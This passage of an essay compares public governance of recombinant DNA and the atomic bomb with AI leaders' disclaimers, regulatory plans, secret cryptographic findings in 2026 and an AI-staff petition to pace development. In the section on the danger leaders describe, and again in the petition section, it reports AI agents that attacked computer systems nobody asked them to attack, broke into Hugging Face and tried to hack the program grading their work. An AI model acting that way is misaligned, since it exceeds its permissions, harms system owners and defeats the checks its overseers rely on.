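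Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, revisited the hearings in "Recombining Representation", an essay in *Science* for the 250th anniversary of American independence. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* summarizes the essay. It calls the board one of the earliest cases of direct public involvement in governing biotechnology and describes it as quieter than the spectacle that led to it. Krimsky had gone further, writing that "the other way" of deciding was what mattered most in Cambridge, not the outcome.

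Krimsky had sat on the board he described, and reviewers of his book accused him of bias. Leber argues that he, Weiner and others made Cambridge into a myth. In Leber's account, much the same scientists made much the same arguments before the council as they had inside Harvard, which was already close to approving the laboratory. Leber's correction is useful but understates the change. Harvard's committees could not have made private companies follow the rules, and a technician could not have voted the committees' members out.

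### What one city could not settle

The board reached nearly the same conclusion as the NIH, so Cambridge is a weak test of what happens when citizens and experts disagree. If the board had recommended a permanent ban, the council would have had to side with either the board or two universities, and nobody can tell which it would have chosen.

The city could also control only its own territory. Ackermann supported the ordinance partly because she thought a ban would be useless. If scientists couldn't do the work in their laboratories, she said, they would go to neighboring Belmont and "do it in their basements". The danger could also spread beyond the city. When the *Phoenix* asked about the safety of residents, the chairman of Harvard's biohazards committee replied that people came to Harvard from all over, so if an organism escaped "we might as well be talking about the world". He meant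 to play down the local risk, but he gave a good reason why Cambridge could not consent on everyone's behalf.

The board also did not take up the questions the Asilomar organizers had left out. Its report called the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge". Sullivan had asked the board about public health in one city, and it answered that question. In October 1976, The Harvard Crimson's opinion piece *DNA There Is Time to Think* had urged the board to recommend a federal debate on the ethics of the research. It contrasted the research with the race for the atomic bomb, which it said had left no time for debate.

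Americans had a national discussion of a sort in March 1977, when the National Academy of Sciences held a public forum with clergy, philosophers and a union official on the programme. Members of the public brought up cloning, eugenics and profit. Wald regretted that the discussion kept returning to safety, and said people turned to it "with relief" because it was "smaller and more handleable". The Asilomar organizers were therefore not the only reason the larger questions got so little attention. Kennedy pressed for federal controls that year, but in September he withdrew support from his own bill.

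### The industry that came afterwards

Cambridge is now one of the world's largest biotechnology centres, and 130 companies hold permits for biological research there. Rice University partly credits the policies that came out of the hearings for this. There is good evidence that the policies helped, though they were not the main reason companies came.

Biogen, a company Gilbert had helped to found, looked for an American site in 1980. One investor warned that Cambridge's biohazards committee would limit its work. But its scientific advisers insisted on being close to MIT and Harvard, which in practice meant Cambridge, and an executive noted that the battle had "been fought" there, while the surrounding towns were uncertain. Biogen then found that the city had repealed its 1977 rules by mistake, and helped to write new ones. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, and resisted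 only a yearly review that might have closed a plant it had spent millions on. The council passed the new ordinance in 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against.

Another company, the Genetics Institute, met the opposition that Biogen had avoided. Its founder, Ptashne, chose a building in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA, and offered to swallow anything the company made. Two hundred residents came to a meeting and were not reassured. One alderman asked how residents should feel if scientists themselves had found the subject frightening five years earlier. The company gave up the site, met more opposition in Boston, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. By 2024 about ninety communities around Boston had passed rules on recombinant DNA, often because developers and lenders wanted a settled procedure.

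Genentech, however, chose South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation, and it prospered too. Cambridge therefore shows that public control need not drive an industry away, but it is poor evidence that an industry needs such control to grow.

Commercial success is also weak evidence that the residents had agreed. The 1977 rules dealt with university research, which rarely involved cultures of more than ten litres. Biogen soon wanted to grow bacteria on a scale 100 times greater than the city allowed. A former member of the review board had helped to approve P3 research, but she did not think that approval covered a factory. At a hearing in 1980, speaking as "Mrs. Average Citizen", she said that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened" and that industry was once again coming to "an uninformed population".

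Two years later, when Biogen applied to expand, no residents came to object. The city had lost much of its manufacturing and needed jobs and taxes. Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company to come. As an elected mayor, Vellucci had more right than a biologist to speak for East Cambridge, but his constituents could not be sure he was telling them what he thought.

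### The Spirit of Asilomar, 2025

Campos also helped organize the second attempt, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", which brought about 300 people from 25 countries to Asilomar in February 2025. Cernea Clark (2025) reports in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that Campos opened the meeting by describing three competing memories of 1975. Some people remember a model of responsible self-government, others needless interference with science, and others an "elitist, exclusionary and self-serving" attempt to escape regulation.

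The organizers took the last of these memories seriously and invited social scientists, policymakers, artists, critics of genetic engineering, members of Indigenous groups, and 60 young researchers. The agenda included biological weapons, which Baltimore had ruled out as a topic in 1975, along with artificial intelligence, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and the public's role in biotechnology.

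The participants were too many, and their interests too different, for them to agree on one statement, and the organizers did not ask them to. Small groups drafted texts called entreaties, which participants revised and discussed online for about three months. Any entreaty endorsed by at least 10 per cent of the participants, or about 30 people, went into a public archive. In June 2025 Campos announced that 27 had met this threshold, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

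One of the entreaties condemns biological weapons, and another suggests levels of access to the data behind AI models for biology, similar to the safety levels for laboratories. Others describe a different economy, with community laboratories and shared ownership. Two set out the arguments for and against using genetic engineering in conservation and express hope that the sides will work together.

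The wider guest list clearly broadened the knowledge in the room, but it did not ensure that people discussed everything important. Cobb, who was there, noticed that nobody debated human genetic engineering, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, or gene drives, which can spread an engineered trait through a wild species. The organizers had not excluded these subjects, and had explicitly suggested one of them. Nobody decided to leave out human genetic engineering in 2025, whereas in 1975 Baltimore had announced that it was off the agenda, so people could at least object.

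### Whether an entreaty can do the work of a promise

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, compares the two meetings in Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026). She uses speech act theory, which treats talk as a way of doing things as well as describing them. In this theory, a "commissive" is a commitment and a "directive" is a request. A "declaration" makes something true by saying it, as when someone with the authority to do so says that a meeting is adjourned.

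Nerlich argues that the scientists in 1975 committed themselves not to proceed without containment, and that the NIH could turn that commitment into something like a declaration, which bound people who had never been to Asilomar. In her view, an entreaty, which the entreaties' website defines as "a humble but urgent request for engagement", is a directive. Its signers promise nothing, so a regulator has nothing to ratify. She applauds the organizers for accepting disagreement, but thinks that 27 separate requests spread responsibility so thinly that nobody can hold the signers to account.

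She is right about the difference in accountability. If a biologist had voted for the 1975 rules and then broken them, her colleagues could have held that vote against her, but someone who signed the entreaty against biological weapons and then did nothing more about them would have broken no promise.

She is less convincing on what a regulator can adopt. The members of the Cambridge review board did no recombinant DNA research and made no commitments, yet the council made their advice law within weeks. It could do so because the advice was specific and the council had asked for it. A detailed entreaty on data access could likewise become a regulation if an agency wanted one. The vaguer entreaties could not, but a vague promise would be no easier to enforce.

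A commitment is also less effective when the people making it do not control the result. Participants in 2025 discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses known to infect people out of the training data, but within a month of its publication a user had added those sequences back and posted the new version online. The developers' restraint, like that of the biologists in 1974, was voluntary, and it made little difference. In such cases it makes sense to ask governments or journals to act, because a promise by the participants would not be enough.

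The argument for publishing disagreement is that agreement can be misleading. The Scientific Panel did not tell Stimson that Lawrence had hesitated, and people at Asilomar in 1975 voted by show of hands for a text they had not seen in its final form. The entreaties name their authors and endorsers, so readers can see who supported each one and how many did. Cobb calls them "beginnings, not conclusions", and a biologist at the meeting compared it to the first leg of a relay race.

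That is useful to someone who wants to know what informed people think, but less useful to an official who has to write a rule, because a threshold of 10 per cent would allow two contradictory texts to pass, each with the backing of a tenth of the participants. The other nine-tenths might have disagreed with the text or never read it. The organizers could have asked everyone to vote for or against each text and published the totals, to show where participants disagreed and by how much.

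Nerlich's last criticism, which applies to both meetings, is that the public appears mainly as an audience for scientists, or as people to consult afterwards, and rarely has the power to withhold consent. The participants in 2025 came from many more places and professions than those in 1975, but the organizers had invited both groups. Sullivan also picked the members of the Cambridge board himself, but he worked for an elected council that had asked for the board and could reject its advice. Residents who disliked the result could vote against the councillors.

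## What AI leaders claim and what they disclaim

Unlike the councillors of Cambridge, the people who run Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI do not answer to voters. Some have said they should not hold so much power. They have also given reasons for building more capable AI in the meantime and published plans for handing some of their decisions to governments or new institutions.

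### Disclaiming the right to decide

When Cooper asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, Amodei's full answer was "No one. Honestly, no one." Rogelberg reports that in the same interview he called himself "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him telling a podcast three months later that power in the industry had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident".

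Teller had also called it an accident that he and his colleagues worked out the bomb, and concluded that this gave them no special say in its use. Amodei draws a weaker conclusion. He asks for regulation but keeps building AI. Accident explains only part of Anthropic's position. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found the company in 2021. Its strategy is to improve the industry's safety by example, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this works better for the company in the lead. Anthropic therefore had a reason to seek the power that makes him uncomfortable.

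OpenAI disclaimed authority as a company in its June 2026 *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which says that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules, and that no one lab or company should decide the pace of innovation. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the blueprint came out a day after a White House executive order on AI, in the week Altman met congressional leaders, so OpenAI was also trying to influence a law. The blueprint's wording leaves the companies some room, since firms that set rules together, or alongside a government, would not be "acting alone".

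Other statements sound like disclaimers but do not settle who should decide. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* takes its title from a remark Altman made in August and connects it with his worry about a few powerful companies. In November Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. That principle does not specify which humans, so five executives in firm control of their own systems would satisfy it.

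Amodei and OpenAI deny that they are entitled to decide. The Scientific Panel disclaimed competence as well, but Amodei hardly does. He admits many mistakes but thinks Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy". His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, makes recommendations on taxes, drug approval, civil liberties and foreign policy as well as AI testing.

### Reasons for going ahead

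The leaders' simplest reason for continuing is that AI could do a great deal of good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei predicted that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and added that his own father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman point to new treatments, scientific discovery and defence against cyberattacks. In OpenAI's memo *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Hassabis wrote in July that AI could bring "a new age for humanity", according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

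This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that stopping would do no harm. A delay would harm some patients, as the moratorium of 1974 did. But even if AI would benefit everyone, that doesn't mean everyone has agreed to it, and some patients might choose to wait longer for a cure if the wait made a catastrophe less likely.

Another reason is that somebody else will build the technology if they do not. Amodei wrote in September that abstaining "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) had called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Manhattan Project scientists had feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Germany's surrender removed that reason, though most of them kept working. No comparable event is likely to end the rivalry with authoritarian states, so this reason could justify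 building AI for as long as such states exist. It also supports a government programme at least as well as a private one, so it does not explain why a company should make the decisions.

Amodei therefore also has to argue that the world is safer with Anthropic than without it. He calls the mechanism a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Publishing safety methods and risk analyses is meant to have a similar effect.

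The argument works only if these good effects outweigh the harm Anthropic does by speeding up the competition. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the tradeoff is a bad one. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and points out that a company could set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this in a footnote but thinks the effect would be weaker. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the benefits outweigh the harm, because nobody can observe what the industry would have done without Anthropic.

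Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is more than the physicists offered before Trinity, unless one trusts Compton's threshold. But Anthropic itself would decide whether the condition for stopping had been met, and people who already believe the work is unsafe cannot invoke it.

### The danger they describe

In September Amodei based his worry on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet" and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened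 at Anthropic.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even a "perfectly aligned" AI, one that fully shared its makers' intentions, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Hassabis, who runs one of the main competing AI labs, has warned that commercial and geopolitical competition is making AI's risks worse.

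Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ball recounts in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that Coxon's Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger supported him and estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. With about eight billion people alive, that is more than 800 million expected deaths. The estimated chance is also more than 30,000 times the three-in-a-million risk at which Compton supposedly would have stopped the bomb project.

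Ball complains that journalists hardly asked where this estimate came from and assumed that the people making the technology must know best. He is right that building AI systems does not by itself make anyone good at forecasting extinction, and a guess of 10 per cent could be as loosely founded as Compton's figure. But even if Hubinger's estimate was a thousand times too high, the corrected figure would still be about thirty times Compton's threshold.

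In his November essay, Amodei objects to treating AI risk as a fixed probability, a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because its size depends on what developers and governments do. He writes that with the right choices "we can make" the risks "very small". Care can change the odds, as a surgeon's skill does in an operation, but the surgeon can still tell a patient how often the operation goes wrong in her hospital. When a company asks people to accept a risk, those people need at least a rough estimate of it, based on how the company and its rivals will probably behave.

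AI leaders have at least told the public what they fear. Anyone can read Amodei's essays, and members of Congress can summon him to explain them. When a few physicists considered in 1942 whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, almost nobody else could have objected.

### Plans for handing authority over

In June and July 2026 the leaders of three companies proposed institutions that could check their companies' work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reports that in early June Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute, wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause". The following week Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organization that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", according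 to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

The more detailed plans borrow from existing bodies and differ mainly in who could refuse permission. Amodei bases his plan on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an unsafe aircraft. Every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need testing by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

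Hassabis modeled his proposed watchdog on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Companies would at first share new models with the watchdog voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. He wanted it running within months, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If the watchdog found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown.

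In the *Financial Times*, Altman proposed an American-led international forum. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his plan to offer the technology to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Axios compares the proposal to the International Atomic Energy Agency, with access to models and markets as the reward for compliance.

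Musk, Altman and the head of Microsoft praised Hassabis's plan. In September Musk also backed the general direction of Amodei's proposals for slowing the field.

All three plans put the United States in charge, although the dangers they describe would extend beyond its borders. The computer scientist Wendy Hall and her co-writers made this objection to Altman in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, which argues that the technology is too important to leave to a handful of companies "or a small number of powerful states", and looks to the United Nations instead. An American regulator would get its authority from American voters, not from people in Kenya or Brazil, who could lose as much from a catastrophe.

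| Type of statement | 1945 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaiming the right to decide | The Scientific Panel: scientists have no "proprietary rights" in the question | Amodei: no one elected him. OpenAI: democratic governments must determine the rules |
| Giving reasons to go ahead | The Scientific Panel: an obligation to use the bomb to save American lives | Amodei: cures for disease, and keeping AI from authoritarian powers. OpenAI: building smarter AI is "imperative" |
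| Proposing that others take charge | The Franck Report: international control is for "statesmen and international lawyers" | Amodei: a federal regulator. Hassabis: a supervised industry body. Altman: an American-led forum |

The Panel and the AI companies make similar disclaimers, but the companies have far more power over what they build. The government owned the bomb, so the Panel was correct that it had no right to decide about it. The AI companies own their models and choose when to train and release them. A company's disclaimer is not yet true, and the company would have to give up some of that control to make it true.

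Governments have been slow to take up the leaders' proposals. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen found that by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

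### What they would do without the disclaimer

The Scientific Panel's disclaimer did not change its advice, and these leaders' disclaimers may not have changed their actions either. If Amodei had told Cooper that his knowledge entitled him to decide, Anthropic would presumably have trained much the same models. His answer, "No one", was candid, but on its own it did not require him to do anything differently.

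Some of Amodei's other conduct is harder to explain unless he meant what he said. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require companies to disclose safety information, and gave $20 million to a political group that campaigns for AI regulation. In September he also committed Anthropic, whatever its rivals did, to giving outside evaluators such as the non-profit METR the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic had begun working with them by the end of November.

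In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but doubts that such evaluators can restrain him. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and backs them with large fines. He argues that underpaid evaluators at Anthropic would eventually apply for jobs with the company, while well-paid ones would depend on people who have invested in it. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Inspectors in that position can still help by telling the public what they find, but they cannot stop a release.

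OpenAI's conduct is mixed too. In the June memo that proposed a body able to slow development, Altman and Pachocki also said they were working towards an "automated AI researcher". They expected AI to be doing perhaps a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Supporting such a body is compatible with this work if OpenAI would slow down only when everyone did. In the November memo, the company asked for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for proof of safeguards before each new threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since having to prove safeguards could delay a model. But the limits do not bind the industry much if it can keep revising them.

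Google DeepMind and xAI have given outsiders less to test. Under Hassabis's plan, Google would at first submit its models voluntarily. Musk signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced models, and he started xAI the same year. He has praised his rivals' plans, but that praise did not commit him to anything further.

It would be unfair to expect a leader who means what he says to stop work alone. Anthropic argued in June that if only the careful companies slow down, the "least cautious" ones catch up. But a company can admit inspectors, accept liability for harm and publish its risk estimates whatever its rivals do. Karpf adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and takes this to show that commercial ambition comes first. Anthropic has since postponed part of the training of its next model by six weeks, so it does sometimes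 delay work because of its worries.

### The cryptographic findings of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the companies had to decide what the public should know. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast in the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration then asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it. He could not establish whether all the companies paused. The companies and the government kept the matter secret for months.

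On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Outside experts judged the attack impractical. On 2 December the NSA, citing private disclosures from AI companies, urged everyone to adopt such "post-quantum" standards faster. The same day, it and other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes security experts struggling to tell how serious the danger was while the price of Bitcoin plunged.

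Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December to calm people. The companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the attack of 30 November and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

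As far as anyone outside can tell, some company staff and some security officials decided between them what the public could know. The companies chose to look for weaknesses and to report them. They describe what followed as "close consultation on what to disclose and when", which leaves unclear who would have prevailed in a disagreement. The government controlled at least some of the timing, because the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies expected. The joint statement does not mention Congress or a court.

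They had a good case for keeping the methods secret. Someone who discovers a security flaw should warn the people at risk, but has no duty to show attackers how to exploit it. The NSA told organizations what to install, and they could follow that advice without knowing the mathematics. This served the public better than the Franck Report, which reached only officials before the danger it described became real.

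The secrecy did have drawbacks for people who were not consulted. If a spy copied someone's encrypted messages last year, that person might want to know which systems are weak, but the joint statement does not name them. People in other countries rely on the same cryptography, yet the companies mention consulting only the American government. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it reads foreign messages and can benefit from flaws that others have not repaired. However, its call for a rapid change of standards is evidence that it put defence first in this case.

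The reported request to pause is a hard test of the companies' disclaimers. OpenAI had said that decisions about pace belong to democratic processes. In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause, defended testing as "best practice in cryptography", and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. She may well be right, but her view supports the companies' own judgement against the government's request. Their disclaimers meant little if they continued after an elected administration had asked them to stop.

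Even if they did pause, a private request from an intelligence agency is a poor example of a democratic process. VandeHei writes that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the officials acted sensibly. Officials who answer to an elected president have a better claim to decide than a company does, but voters cannot judge those officials' decisions if they never hear of the request.

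### Regulatory capture and exaggeration

Many critics think the leaders ask for regulation because it would help their companies. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had stopped a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. LeCun thought the aim was to regulate open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, "out of existence". He had an interest too, because Meta published such models.

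David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made the economic argument against Amodei's November plan. Audits and risk assessments are largely fixed costs. If each cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in sales could easily absorb the expense, but a start-up with $5 million in sales would have to close. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his earlier complaint that a regulator would create long queues and handicap America against China.

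The objection has merit, but how much depends on whom a law would cover. Amodei's June plan applied only to models above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt most start-ups. Large companies would still have an advantage over a newcomer trying to cross the threshold. Exempting small models is also risky, since people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

Other critics accuse the leaders of wanting too little law. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* the charge that OpenAI's policy ideas were a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Karpf thinks that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself and that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* lends some support to the first claim by reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing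 their own standards body before Amodei's September essay. Stanger (2026) objects in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that a few private firms are in effect writing rules for public life without input from citizens.

Amodei's later proposals answer part of this. In November he asked Congress for a law that would let the government block training as well as releases, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Mowshowitz quotes him saying that states should mostly be free to go further, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. A firm that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask to remain open to lawsuits. But these are requests that Congress may never grant. The companies' lobbying on particular bills that would cost them money will be better evidence.

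Ball complains instead that the companies exaggerate. He argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and that its warnings of extinction feed the myth. By his account, the leaders have chosen what people debate, much as the organizers did at Asilomar. People debating whether superintelligence will kill us may spend less time discussing who owns it.

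Amodei denies that the warnings are a form of advertising. "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest," he said in February, and in June he called it his duty to be open about them. His claim about commercial interest is only partly convincing. CBS News describes safety as the centre of Anthropic's brand and puts business customers at about 80 per cent of its revenue, and Amodei himself has said that businesses value trust and reliability. A reputation for candour could therefore increase that revenue. But a profitable warning can still be true, and critics would need to show that the danger is small, which they cannot do by pointing to motives.

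He also wrote in June that public concern in response to such warnings "constitutes democratic accountability working as it should". That is an overstatement, because people alarmed by an essay have been informed, but they can hold its author to account only if some institution lets them overrule him.

Even so, it is better for a leader to disclaim authority than to claim it, because others can then hold him to his words. If Altman or Amodei had said that building AI gave him the right to decide humanity's future, his staff and customers could not have used his own statements against him. If OpenAI ever resists a law Congress passed to slow it down, its opponents can quote the June 2026 blueprint.

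## The 2026 petition by AI company staff and its predecessors

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement released on 28 July and signed by 1,134 people who worked for leading AI companies, asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The statement is the AI industry's closest equivalent to Szilard's petition or the moratorium letter of 1974. Unlike both, it has signers who run the companies whose work worries them.

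### A request for an option

The signers argue that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of designing their successors. Nobody can predict how much this would speed up development, but in their view the systems might become more capable faster than people learn to understand or control them. Society may therefore need a way to gain time. However, each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone at once. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

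The AI company staff who signed the 2026 petition wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party's support, but they were not asking anyone to slow down in July. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The request is also so vague that it would be hard to say when the government had granted it. A small research grant and a treaty with inspectors could both count as support for such tools. The 2026 statement doesn't identify the work that engineers might one day be asked to stop, whereas Berg's letter was specific enough for biologists to tell whether it covered their experiments.

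The petition's looseness probably made it easier to sign. More than 1,200 people signed within a day, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatures in early August. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, backed the project, according to the Thai news site RYT9. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that staff of smaller laboratories, such as Thinking Machines, signed alongside those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

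Amodei and his co-founders Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan signed. So did Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety. Altman is not among the first twenty names on the list, although two of his senior colleagues are. But he told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials.

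Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition within hours. In its endorsement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerates enough. Meta's leaders disagreed. On the day Zhao signed, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

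### Beside the letters of 1945 and 1974

| | Szilard petition, July 1945 | Moratorium letter, July 1974 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 70 people at the Met Lab, nearly all scientists or their assistants | 11 biologists, including leaders of the field | 1,134 AI company staff on the first day, later 1,324, including one chief executive of a leading company |
| To whom | President Truman | Scientists everywhere, with a further request to the director of the NIH | The US government |
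| Secret or public | Secret until 1958 | Public, in three journals | Public, on a website |
| What they asked | Do not use the bomb unless Japan has seen detailed terms and refused them | Put off two types of experiment | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development |
| What they bound themselves to | Nothing | Putting off the same experiments | Nothing |
| Whether their superiors backed it | No. Army officers held it up | Yes. They wrote for the National Research Council | Anthropic and OpenAI did. Meta's chief executive attacked rivals' warnings |
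| What followed | The bombing of Hiroshima, before Truman had seen the petition | No known violation, then Asilomar and the NIH guidelines | Some pauses by companies, a lawsuit, and no new law by early December |

In 1945 and 2026 the signers asked the state to act, while the biologists asked scientists to stop and stopped their own work too. *Pacing the Frontier* contains no promises, so its signers can keep working as fast as before.

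Szilard's group had a good reason to promise nothing. The Army owned the bomb, and by July 1945 it could have used one even if everyone at the Met Lab had stopped work. Most of the 2026 signers are in a similar position, since one engineer cannot slow Google. Amodei, however, could have added a promise about what Anthropic would do. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made the obvious complaint: "It is their company. They could just stop."

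The other thousand signers may also have had more power than they used. Companies would struggle to automate AI research if the people automating it refused. The signers could have promised to stop that part of their work once, for example, two-thirds of their counterparts at rival companies had promised the same. Nobody would have given up anything until enough people joined. Such a pledge would have been hard to word, and some people might have lost their jobs over it, but it would have been much more like the letter of 1974. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, came closest to suggesting this when he wrote in a comment beside his signature that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

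The 2026 petition had one advantage over Szilard's. Szilard had to call his signers "a sample of the population" because nobody outside the project could have an opinion about the bomb. The AI staff published their warning, so they did not have to guess what the public would think, and anyone who disagreed could say so the same day.

But their signatures are weaker evidence of conviction. Szilard's signers opposed the people in charge, and some of them later suffered for it. At Anthropic the chief executive signed and the company agreed, so an employee who believed in the cause risked very little, and one who did not might have found it awkward not to sign. A graduate student in 1974 was in a similar position when the leaders of her field asked her to wait.

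### Why rivals say they cannot stop alone

The petition depends on the claim that no company can slow down by itself without losing out. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, after a game theory puzzle in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose there are only two AI companies, Alpha and Beta, and each must either slow down or race. In each cell, Alpha's payoff comes first, and higher is better.

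| | Beta slows | Beta races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alpha races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Beta slows, Alpha gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If Beta races, Alpha gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So Alpha does better by racing whatever Beta does, and Beta can reason the same way. They both race and get 1 each, though each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed. A promise to slow doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

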